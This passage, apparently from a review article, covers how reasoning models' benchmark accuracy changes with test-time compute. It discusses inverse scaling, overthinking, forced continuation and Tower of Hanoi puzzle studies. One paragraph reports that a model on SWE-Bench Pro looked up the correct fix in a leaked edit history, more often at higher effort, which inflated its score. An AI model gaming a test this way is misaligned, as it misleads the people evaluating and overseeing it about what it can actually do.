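| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 56.6% | 80.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 68.6% | 70.7% |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | 89.6% | 95.6% | 95.4% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 92.2% | 93.4% | 92.9% |

The AIME score nearly doubles, while the school arithmetic score barely changes. The middle AIME score is probably a poor estimate, because the benchmark has only 30 questions and the official result at medium effort is 72.1%. Prucs and colleagues also found that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. We would expect this even if longer chains always helped, because hard problems lead to both long chains and wrong answers.

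The results include two pairs of models of the same size, with one model in each pair trained to write long chains of reasoning. The thinking version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters scored 76.7% on AIME 2025, while the ordinary version scored 50.0%. On school arithmetic, they scored 94.5% and 92.3%. The thinking version was trained differently and also wrote more, so we can't tell from this comparison alone whether the training or the extra writing produced the gain.

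In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tried to separate the gains from training from the gains from longer reasoning. Ord used data from the research group Epoch AI on Claude Sonnet 3.7 at different lengths of reasoning. The scores lay close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of output tokens. Ord then added the October 2024 version of Claude Sonnet 3.5, probably the model that Anthropic trained further to make Sonnet 3.7, and it fell slightly below the line. The vertical gap is the gain from training at equal length, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer reasoning.

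| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer chains | Share from longer chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the MATH problems, the chains grew up to 30 times longer, so the 28-point gain works out to about 19 points per tenfold increase. On the mock AIME, fitting a straight line may overstate the share of the gain due to longer chains (92%), because some scores are close to the end of the scale. Ord also tried S-curves there, and longer chains still accounted for most of the gain.

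Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) used the same data mainly to compare the gains from reasoning with those from extra pre-training. It estimated that early reasoning models gained as much as they would have from about ten times more pre-training compute. According to Ord, Epoch attributed only about half of the improvement to longer chains. Epoch used Sonnet 3.7 with thinking switched off as the baseline, although it still wrote about twice as much as the older model. Ord's method counts those extra tokens as part of the longer chain.

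The 82% is better read as the part of the improvement on MATH that users have to pay for every time they ask a question. Training contributed more than the other 18%, since without it the older model might have gained little from chains 30 times as long. Ord agrees that reinforcement learning made the longer chains productive.

Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) suggests, as a rule of thumb, that 100 times as much test-time compute often raises accuracy on reasoning benchmarks from 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points per tenfold increase. The rule fits Sonnet 3.7 on the mock AIME and several OpenAI models on ARC-AGI-1, a puzzle benchmark. It also fits the original o1 plot, whose slope can be calculated because OpenAI later published a version with relative numbers on the horizontal axis. In the same plot, accuracy rises about half as steeply with compute spent on reinforcement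 learning. Ord notes exceptions to the rule, since some models level off below 80% and others improve more slowly.

These slopes are roughly three to five times as steep as the first three in AISI's study. One likely reason is that AISI's comparisons begin where ordinary budgets end, after models have already solved the easier problems. Another is that problems from a single competition are fairly similar in difficulty, which makes a curve steeper. The way tokens are counted may also matter, because agents re-read their history and ten times as many total tokens can mean only about three times as many tokens written by the model. In that case, a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in total tokens would be about 20 points per tenfold increase in written tokens.

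Ord also found that o3 reached the same scores as o1 with about a third of the tokens, and that GPT-5 did the same relative to o3. This suggests that the newer models are more efficient, whereas AISI found that most progress came from reach and reliability. Both findings can be right because, at 30 points per tenfold increase in tokens, shifting a straight line left by a factor of three is the same as raising it by about 14 points. The two changes look identical on a curve for a whole benchmark, so McFadyen and colleagues had to compare models task by task.

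Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection in reply to Ord. Suppose an AI uses $5 of tokens on a job a human would do for $100, and $50 on a job a human would do for $1,000. Its spending has risen tenfold, but it still costs 5% as much as the human. Redwood would count a gain as inference scaling only if it came from raising that percentage. If newer models do larger jobs at the same low percentage, rising token use doesn't bring them any closer to being uneconomic. The objection seems right about costs, and it matters most for agent benchmarks, where tasks vary widely in size. It applies less to the AIME slopes, since the problems in one exam are much closer in size.

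### Why one score isn't enough

Most published results are still reported as a single number. Noam Brown, one of the researchers behind o1, argues against this practice in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* (2026). As models improve, their performance depends more and more on test-time compute, so he argues that a single number hides trends in both capability and safety. Brown proposes plotting performance against compute and making developers' preparedness frameworks (their rules for handling dangerous capabilities) account for realistic high-compute use.

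The usual defence of a single score, that the tester raised the token budget until the score stopped rising, works only if the score levels off at a budget the tester can afford. Otherwise the score depends on how much the tester was willing to spend, and the ranking of models can change with the budget. Suppose model A scores 60% with 1 million tokens and gains 5 points per tenfold increase, while model B scores 55% and gains 12. A leads by 5 points at 1 million tokens, but B leads by 2 at 10 million and by 9 at 100 million.

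Experienced researchers can misjudge where scores will plateau. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor*, the blogger joelbkr recalls collecting early results on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning research tasks. The models seemed so clumsy that the team thought the curves would have to flatten soon, but the curves kept rising as more data came in. The budget included repeated samples, so the example supports Brown's point about single scores more than it supports the claim that long serial thinking helps.

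Readers often can't tell where a published score falls on the curve because its source doesn't give the token budget. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of scores on their seven benchmarks, and 42 gave none.

In a note on metrics, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, considers a raw score at a reasonable budget sufficient if the curve of score against tokens is nearly flat. SWE-Bench Pro above 16 million tokens would qualify. If the curve is still rising, METR suggests also reporting its slope or the cost of reaching a fixed score. METR also cites an AISI cyber analysis that deliberately limited models to 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, they succeeded too often for the researchers to estimate how long a task the models could handle.

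Some curves are available for models from autumn 2026, mostly by effort setting. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, at maximum effort, matched Claude Fable 5.1's score on the firm's Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, while using 27,000 output tokens per task to Fable's 78,000. According to Tabbit's summary of the firm's data, going from high to maximum effort raised Astra's score by 2 points, to 53, and its cost per task from $1.72 to $3.26. That is about 7 index points per tenfold increase in cost, though rounding alone could put the figure anywhere from 4 to 11. Astra also scored 53 at the setting just below maximum.

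*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) reports that more effort made the whole test cheaper to run. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. ARC Prize ran Astra with two kinds of software. One carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, while the other also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

| Effort | Notes only: score | Notes only: cost | Reasoning preserved: score | Reasoning preserved: cost |
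|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With notes only, raising effort from low to maximum added 45 points and cut the cost by about a third, presumably because a model that plans its moves better needs fewer of them. Because the cost fell, this gain can't sensibly be expressed as points per tenfold increase in spending. Preserving the reasoning made a much larger difference than the effort setting did. At low effort, it raised the score by 80 points and nearly halved the cost.

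## When does more thinking stop helping, or do harm?

Accuracy can stop rising with more tokens because the test is nearly solved, the remaining problems are beyond the model, the test's rules cut runs short, or the model has stopped using its budget well. These cases look alike on a plot, but a larger budget would have very different effects in each. A falling curve is stronger evidence that more thinking does harm, but many reported falls come from comparing long answers with short ones rather than from changing a model's budget.

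### Four causes of a flat curve

More thinking can add little when a model already answers nearly every question on a test correctly. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.7% on the 2026 AIME at low effort and 99.7% at high effort, so a higher setting could have added at most 0.3 percentage points.

Accuracy can also start near zero and rise only slightly with more thinking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests models on 85 questions about images. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to extra high multiplied the cost per question by almost 100 but raised the score only from 2.4% to 10.6%, or from two right answers to nine. Claude Fable 5 scored no higher at 31 times the cost. According to the paper, this is because the models don't pick out the right details in the image, and reasoning for longer about the wrong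 ones doesn't help.

Most agent tests limit time, steps or spending, so a model that thinks longer at each step may reach the limit before it finishes the work. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of agents that carry out experiments, some runs of Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort reached the budget limit, and the researchers reran them with twice the budget.

Finally, a model's answers can stop improving with plenty of budget left, perhaps because training never rewarded it for running that long. This seems to happen on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations. McFadyen and colleagues found that single runs stopped improving before 16,000 tokens. But when they split a 10-million-token budget across ten fresh runs, the share of conversations with at least one good answer rose from 50% to 78%. Some of that gain comes from counting the best of ten tries, but the models could produce better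 answers than their single long runs did.

To interpret a plateau, we need to know how the runs ended and whether feedback or a fresh start would raise the same model's score. If neither helps but a newer model does much better at the same budget, the older model probably lacked the ability.

### Which models flattened, and where

McFadyen and colleagues say a curve has plateaued when it gains less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens, or 0.3 points in the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, 0.3 points is one and a half runs, so a curve with one success in that doubling counts as "flat" and a curve with two counts as "rising". On FrontierMath, with only 60 runs, one success in the last doubling gives a slope of 5.5 points per tenfold increase. The rule is useful for sorting curves, but it is too imprecise to show exactly where any one of them plateaus.

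The caps in this table include text that the model re-reads:

| Benchmark | Token cap | Still rising at the cap | Flat by the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 10 million | All six models | None |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 50 million | All ten models | None |
| The Last Ones | 100 million | Three models | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Mythos Preview |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | Most of the newer models | Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 |
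| Humanity's Last Exam, no feedback | 5 million | Opus 4.6 | The other five |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with feedback | 5 million | Opus 4, Opus 4.6 | The other four |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | GPT-5, GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, each in at least one feedback condition |
| HealthBench | 10 million | None | All six |

On The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, only two models levelled off. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest tested, probably got stuck at a stage it couldn't pass, while Mythos Preview, the newest, had already completed most of the 32 steps. On FrontierMath, only the two oldest models clearly flattened early, so a plateau in one generation of models doesn't reliably predict one in the next. Opus 4's plateau on Humanity's Last Exam disappeared when it was told whether its answers were right, which suggests that it had been settling on wrong answers while it still had budget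 left.

The way runs ended supports this reading. Without feedback, 92% to 100% of runs on each main benchmark except TerminalBench stopped because the model kept submitting essentially the same answer, so a larger budget would have changed little for them. On TerminalBench, 34% of runs used the whole budget, and a larger one could directly help those runs.

### Why long answers are wrong more often

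Models write more on hard problems and also get more of them wrong, so their long answers can be less accurate than their short ones even when the extra thinking helps. Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems right using 2,000 tokens on each, and 30% of hard problems right using 20,000 tokens on each. If it would have got only 10% of the hard problems right with 2,000 tokens, the extra thinking tripled its accuracy on them, even though its long answers are right a third as often as its short ones.

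Comparing answers to the same question removes this difference in difficulty. Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, took five answers to each question from several open reasoning models and sorted them by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest, but not consistently more accurate. On questions that a model got right only some of the time, its right answers were shorter on average than its wrong ones, for every model and all four benchmarks.

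This is better evidence, but it still doesn't come from an experiment. A model that makes a mistake early may write a lot while trying to recover, so the mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer. Or the model may keep dropping good ideas too soon. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites earlier work that found 225% more tokens and 418% more changes of approach in wrong answers than in right ones. If dropping ideas too soon is the problem, the model should stay with one idea for longer, and cutting its budget would be the wrong fix.

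One way to measure the effect of extra thinking is to stop the same reasoning chain at many points and ask for an answer at each. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with six open models in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, sampling 16 answers about every 256 tokens. On average, 64% of the reasoning tokens came after accuracy had peaked, and accuracy at the end of the chain was 9.0 points below the peak.

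The 9 points overstate the harm, because the peak is the best of about 30 noisy measurements. If the model would be right half the time wherever it stopped on a chain, and 16 answers were sampled at each of 30 points, measured accuracy at the best point would be about 75% by luck alone. The method would then show a nonexistent 25-point loss. The 64% is overstated for the same reason. Guan and colleagues also found that most late steps left accuracy unchanged, so much of the later reasoning was probably wasted but harmless.

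### Tasks on which longer reasoning lowers accuracy

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) set out to build tasks on which longer reasoning makes models worse. They tested nine models from 2025 in two ways. In the first, they set the amount of reasoning through the prompt or an effort setting. In the second, they did not set the amount, but sampled five answers per question and ranked them by length, as Zeng and colleagues had done.

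In their simplest task, the researchers told models something like "You have an apple and an orange", added one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked for the number of fruits, which was always 2. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time with little or no reasoning, but only 85% to 90% of the time with the largest reasoning budgets. When the distractions were pieces of Python code instead, its accuracy fell to about 80%. As OpenAI's o3 reasoned more, its accuracy held steady on the probability version and improved on the Python version. In the reasoning the researchers read, models tended to try to use every piece of information in the prompt, and longer reasoning gave them more opportunity to do so.

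In another task, models predict students' grades from facts about their lives, some of which have little to do with grades. Study hours predict grades best, with a correlation of 0.73. As Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for the other models were mixed. Showing the models 8 or 16 students with their real grades mostly removed the problem, so the harm depended on the model having to guess which facts mattered.

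On the third kind of task, a set of 200 logic puzzles that require keeping track of many clues at once, the two methods gave different results. When Gema and colleagues ranked answers to the same puzzle by length, the longer ones were less accurate for nearly every model. But when they raised the budget, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4 and o3-mini improved overall, and five other models showed no clear trend. Similarly, on questions with five mathematical distractors, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest answers to 30% in its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers controlled the budget.

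The paper suggests that models overthink more when they choose how long to think. A simpler explanation is that runs tend to get longer when they go wrong. Opus 4's accuracy on the counting tasks also fell when the researchers set the thinking budget, which is much better evidence that longer thinking itself does harm. But accuracy didn't fall on four existing sets of arithmetic problems, so the harm may be uncommon outside tasks designed to produce it.

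### Counting answers that flip from right to wrong

Accuracy can stay level while a model gains some answers and loses others. Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *When More Thinking Hurts*, tried to count these changes. They tested two open 32-billion-parameter models on 60 AIME problems at budgets from 500 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, cutting off chains that were too long and adding "Wait" to those that ended early. The better model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, improved quickly at first:

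| Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 500 | 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 37.8% |
| 4,000 | 46.5% |
| 8,000 | 53.8% |
| 12,000 | 55.8% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% |

The final fall of 0.9 points is about half a problem out of 60. Zhou and colleagues put more weight on how often answers flipped between right and wrong. From 1,000 tokens onwards, they report 142 changes from wrong to right and 31 from right to wrong. From 7,000 onwards, changes to wrong answers outnumber changes to right ones by 60 to 55, and from 12,000 onwards by 79 to 24.

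These counts can't be correct as the paper defines them. Changes from wrong to right, minus changes from right to wrong, must equal the change in the number of right answers. The counts would therefore mean a net loss of 55 right answers out of 60 from 12,000 tokens onwards, but accuracy barely changed over that range. The count from 1,000 tokens onwards should also include every later change, so it can't contain fewer changes from right to wrong than the count from 12,000 onwards. The accuracy figures show that this model plateaus near 12,000 tokens, but there is little support for the claim that thinking does more harm than good after 7,000.

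Zhou and colleagues also checked whether accuracy declines in the same way when reasoning chains grow long without being forced to. Accuracy was 54.2% for chains of 6,000 to 8,000 tokens and 47.3% for chains of 12,000 to 16,000. But the two groups come from different problems, and the harder problems presumably produced the longer chains.

### Forcing a model to continue

Adding "Wait" dates from early 2025, when researchers were trying to reproduce o1's curve with open models. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Whenever the model was about to stop thinking, their software blocked the end marker and inserted "Wait". This raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 50% to 57%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains flattened after six insertions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model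 into repetitive loops.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, points out that the lower part of the rising curve in *s1*, which is most of it, comes from cutting the model's reasoning short, and that this makes any model worse. Even models with no training in long reasoning produced a similar curve when Wu cut them off at different lengths. Adding "Wait" twice to the reasoning of four other models raised their average scores by 0 to 3.3 points. The strongest of them, a version of DeepSeek-R1, gave the same answer as before 99% of the time after the first "Wait".

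Zeng and colleagues made models continue for 40 extra steps on AIME problems. The two models weakest at revising their work, QwQ and a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, became steadily less accurate. Three others improved at first, then fluctuated and gained nothing more after about ten steps. No model turned more than 10% of its wrong answers into right ones. The 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time.

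A little algebra shows why continuing can help one model and hurt another. Suppose that in each round a wrong answer becomes right with probability $c$, and a right answer becomes wrong with probability $d$. If accuracy is now $a_n$, then after one more round it is

$$a_{n+1} = a_n(1-d) + (1-a_n)\,c$$

and after many rounds it approaches $c/(c+d)$. With $c$ at 2% and $d$ at 1%, this limit is 67%. A model that starts at 50% gains from continuing, and one that starts at 80% loses, even though both revise their answers in exactly the same way. Forced continuation is therefore most likely to do harm on problems that a model already does well on. An outside check that stops the run at a right answer makes $d$ zero, and then continuing can only help.

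Some of the harm may come from the growing text that the model has to read as it continues. In *Thinking Long, but Short*, Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested two small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, on five benchmarks. When the models were forced to keep thinking in the ordinary way, average accuracy peaked after two added rounds and then declined. The peak was a relative gain of 7% over starting accuracy for the smaller model and 9% for the larger. The researchers then let the models see only the question, their first attempt and the shortest added round so far. With this change, the smaller model levelled off at about 14% above its starting accuracy, even after 100 or more rounds, and the larger one at about 10%.

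This is good evidence that the decline isn't inevitable, but weaker evidence that 100 rounds of thinking are worthwhile. Once a very short round appears, later rounds rarely replace it, so the text the model works from stops changing. Most later rounds are thrown away, which partly explains why the curve stays stable.

### Does the harm appear in models of 2026?

More thinking sometimes stops helping or does harm, but most models released in 2026 gain from it or stay about level. Sun and colleagues tested eight of these models at several effort settings. On the 2026 AIME, seven scored best at their highest setting, though one of the seven did equally well at a lower setting. The eighth, DeepSeek V4 Flash, dropped from 97.3% to 95.3%.

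Scores fell further on TerminalBench, where Kimi K3 went from 80.9% at high effort to 73.0% at maximum, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 85.4% to 82.0% between its top two settings. However, each model attempted each of the 89 tasks only once per setting, and the margins of error overlap. When Sun and colleagues looked at four runs per task on another coding benchmark, models failed tasks at higher effort that they had solved at lower effort about as often as chance would predict. TerminalBench also has time limits, so slower thinking could lower a score without making the reasoning worse.

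The clearest drop in accuracy is on *CaveBench* (2026), a test of physical reasoning from images. A Gemini model answered 31 of 200 six-step questions correctly (15.5%) at low effort and 16 (8.0%) at high effort, a larger drop than chance would usually produce. On the same questions, OpenAI's Sol improved from 59.5% to 74.0%. Sol did get worse on some kinds of apparatus, but each kind had only ten questions, so its drop from 70% to 50% on one kind was a difference of two questions. The paper's tentative explanation is that more effort makes a model consider more details of an image, including some that it misreads.

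*TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on 125 interactive visual puzzles, found no such fall. From the lowest effort level to the highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5's score rose from 29.6% to 74.4% and GPT-6 Astra's from 67.2% to 83.2%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored between 29.6% and 33.6% at every level. *TuringSpace* argues that strong models succeed by thinking more on hard tasks than on easy ones. But Sonnet 5.5 thought for almost the same time on both, and it gained the most from extra effort of all the models tested at several levels.

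None of these tests repeats the counting questions with distractors, so they don't show whether newer models have overcome that weakness. Sun and colleagues also cite the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a large comparison of agents in which higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

Scores that rise with more thinking can also be misleading. On 44 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 61.4% at low effort to 77.3% at extra high. But the project files included an edit history containing the correct fix, which the model looked up on 16% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high. After Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. A test with so few tasks could have missed a modest real gain, but most of the original improvement seems to have come from looking up the answer rather than working it out.

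## What happens as a puzzle is made harder?

On an ordinary benchmark, nobody knows exactly how much work each question requires, so it is hard to tell whether a model stopped too early or went wrong along the way. With some puzzles, a researcher can set the size, and a formula gives the length of the shortest solution.

The usual example is the Tower of Hanoi. It has three pegs, with $n$ disks of different sizes on the first, the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the player first has to move the other $n-1$ to the middle peg, and later has to move them all again to put them on top of it. The smallest number of moves is therefore

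$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1 = 2^n - 1$$

and each extra disk doubles the work. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, estimates that a model needs about 10 tokens to write down one move:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens to list them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 10.5 million |

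A solver that never made a mistake could handle 3.3 more disks with ten times as many tokens. On a test with one puzzle of each size from 1 to 20 disks, its accuracy would rise by 17 percentage points with each tenfold increase in tokens. This is the log-linear gain expected when thresholds are evenly spread. Real models have fallen well short of this gain.

### Apple's puzzle experiments

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, $n$ red and $n$ blue checkers in a row have to swap sides, which takes $(n+1)^2-1$ moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves restacking blocks. Each model tried each puzzle 25 times at each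 size, with up to 64,000 tokens per try. A program checked every move, and one illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

The researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without thinking, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-thinking counterpart, V3. The non-thinking models did as well or better on small puzzles and used fewer tokens. The thinking models were more accurate on medium puzzles, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on large ones. On the Tower of Hanoi, the thinking models began to fail at 7 or 8 disks.

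The reasoning chains grew longer as the puzzles grew, but became shorter near the size where accuracy reached zero, even though the models were mostly far below the token cap. This shortening was largest in OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the researchers put the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that a model only had to follow it, the model still failed at about the same puzzle size.

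The collapse in accuracy looks more sudden than it is because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of 8-disk puzzles and none with 9 disks. If it had the same small chance of a mistake at every move, it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles. That is less than one expected success in 25 tries, so solving none is unsurprising.

But Claude's error rate per move must have been higher on 8 disks than on 5, even in the early moves, so a constant rate doesn't explain its failures. Claude was almost always right on 5 disks, which take 31 moves. If we call that 95%, the same error rate would give 66% on 8 disks, which take 255 moves. Instead, Claude usually went wrong within the first 40 or 50 moves.

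### Which findings survive the replies

Lawsen objected that a model can't list more moves than its output limit allows. This is right for puzzles with 13 or more disks, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those. But 8 disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that the models failed well before the limit. Lawsen suggests that the models deliberately cut their answers short, and cites one that stopped listing moves "to avoid making this too long". That may explain some failures, but a shortened list would just end early, whereas Claude's lists contained wrong moves.

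*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) tested the objection by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. It still failed at around 8 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) puts the limit at roughly 7 or 8 disks for Claude 3.7 and DeepSeek V3.1. The Hanoi result therefore holds up for models of that generation.

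The River Crossing result is much weaker. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and the first version of the Apple study counted these impossible puzzles as failures. Shojaee and colleagues now use fewer than six pairs and point out that their models mostly failed at three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. But Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the solvable puzzles that use a two-person boat, including the one with three pairs. It also reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled most with five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences of moves work. So the early collapse was specific to the models Apple tested, and difficulty depended more on how tightly the rules constrained the solution than on its length.

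Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the 15-disk solution. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues reply that such programs are probably in the training data, and that they wanted to test whether models could carry out the steps themselves. A model that writes a correct program can state the method, but it might still make a mistake when writing out all 32,767 moves. Anyone who just wants the puzzle solved would still prefer the program.

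The finding that giving a model the algorithm doesn't help seems sound for the Tower of Hanoi. The researchers repeated the test on Checker Jumping to show that the finding was more general, but the algorithm they supplied there tries every move and backtracks from dead ends. A model following it still has to search, so the second test is weak evidence about the ability to follow instructions.

Other work suggests that models were limited by how reliably they could carry out steps, and that this limit varied greatly between models. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of a simple task a model could execute in one response. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system built around language models went much further, completing more than a million steps of the Tower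 of Hanoi without a mistake, about as many as 20 disks require.

Reasoning chains shrink past the limit in some setups but not all. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also found that Gemini used fewer tokens per request once the puzzle was too hard. But when two copies of the model worked together in a dialogue, they kept using many tokens and often moved back and forth in loops. Neither study made a model keep thinking on a puzzle where it had stopped early, so we don't know whether the unused tokens would have helped.

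### How much models write as a task grows

The Apple study counted tokens for right and wrong answers alike. Laber and colleagues looked only at correct answers, which is a better guide to how much a successful solution takes. Their five models were versions of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, and their four tasks had 2 to 500 items. The power law they found relates output length $L$ to the number of items $n$:

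$$L(n) \propto n^{\alpha}$$

The exponents below are for the recommended sampling setting, and each range covers the five models:

| Task | Exponent $\alpha$ | Doubling the items multiplies tokens by |
|---|---|---|
| Add up a list of numbers | 0.47–0.80 | 1.4–1.7 |
| Check whether brackets are properly nested | 0.56–0.61 | 1.5 |
| Find the number at a given position in a list | 0.52–0.57 | 1.4–1.5 |
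| Say whether a string has an odd or even number of ones | 0.45–0.70 | 1.4–1.6 |

Across all settings and fits, the exponents ran from 0.41 to 0.89. Larger models solved bigger problems but didn't consistently use fewer tokens.

An exponent below 1 seems odd for addition, since a solver has to look at every number. Laber and colleagues suggest that a model may add several numbers without writing down each step. Fixed overhead could produce the same pattern. If a model always wrote 1,000 tokens of planning and checking, plus 20 for each item, it would write 1,200 tokens for 10 items and 11,000 for 500, an average exponent of 0.57. If long chains are more likely to end in a wrong answer, leaving out the wrong answers also makes length appear to grow more slowly than it does.

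The fits suggest that the models started making errors before they reached the token limit. For the 70-billion-parameter model, a correct sum of 500 numbers takes about 18,000 tokens, less than a quarter of the 75,000 allowed. Yet on lists of that length, the model's accuracy has already fallen three quarters of the way to the floor that the fitted curve approaches for very long lists. A higher limit would hardly help unless the model used the extra tokens to check its work.

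Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning About Reasoning*, prove that for three tasks the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input. They assume that a model can draw only a fixed amount of information from the earlier text each time it writes a token. The tasks are deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros, whether a path connects two points in a network, and whether any two numbers in a list, added to the last one, make a multiple of a given number.

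GPT-5.2 behaved roughly as the proof predicts. With reasoning turned off, its accuracy fell towards chance as inputs grew. At every effort setting from low to high, it was nearly perfect up to the largest size, 101, and its token use grew approximately linearly with input size. Tomlinson and colleagues then turned off its hidden reasoning and told it to work in a set number of visible words. On the network and list tasks, 50 or 100 words weren't enough for larger inputs, but 200 words gave near-perfect accuracy even at size 101. This is what we would expect if the amount of reasoning a problem needs rises with its size, so that a fixed number of words that is enough for small inputs eventually becomes too few.

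### Other tasks and newer models

Hanoi and addition have simple, well-known methods. A study at Microsoft covered a wider range of problems. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues, in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), tested nine models on eight tasks, running each model five times. Comparing OpenAI's o1 with its conventional model GPT-4o shows how much the benefit of reasoning varied:

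| Task | GPT-4o | o1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical constraints (3SAT) | 13.0% | 88.9% | 75.9 points |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3% | 73.3% | 66.0 points |
| Calendar planning | 27.9% | 86.1% | 58.2 points |
| Shortest route through every city | 10.2% | 45.8% | 35.6 points |
| Mazes | 45.1% | 80.0% | 34.9 points |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 48.1% | 76.7% | 28.6 points |
| Positions on a map | 66.4% | 83.8% | 17.4 points |

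These differences reflect training as well as longer chains. Balachandran and colleagues also varied the difficulty within some tasks, for example by adding cities to the route problem or leaving fewer suitable times in the calendar. They found that the gains shrank as problems became harder. Models that used more tokens also didn't reliably do better than other models. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but their scores were within 3 points of each other.

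More recent tests still find steep falls in accuracy, but the models write more as the puzzles get harder. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5's accuracy dropped from 83.8% on the easiest puzzles to 5.7% on the hardest, while DeepSeek V3.2 and the largest Qwen3 model dropped to zero. The models' average output rose from roughly 4,000–11,000 tokens to 20,000–61,000. This is further evidence that only some models cut their reasoning short, and only on some puzzles. The results don't show that longer reasoning lowered accuracy, because the harder puzzles led the models to write more.

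*From Pixels to BFS* (2026) directly varied reasoning effort on mazes that models had to read from images. GPT-5.4 solved 12 mazes with no reasoning, 85 at low effort and 91 at medium. GPT-5.5 solved 15, 92 and 96 at the same settings. On the 16 hardest mazes, GPT-5.4 solved 13 at both low and medium effort. *From Pixels to BFS* interpreted this as a sign that the other three needed a different ability, but GPT-5.5 solved all 16 at medium effort. The Claude models solved only 2 to 6 mazes, whether or not they reasoned.

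### What puzzles leave out

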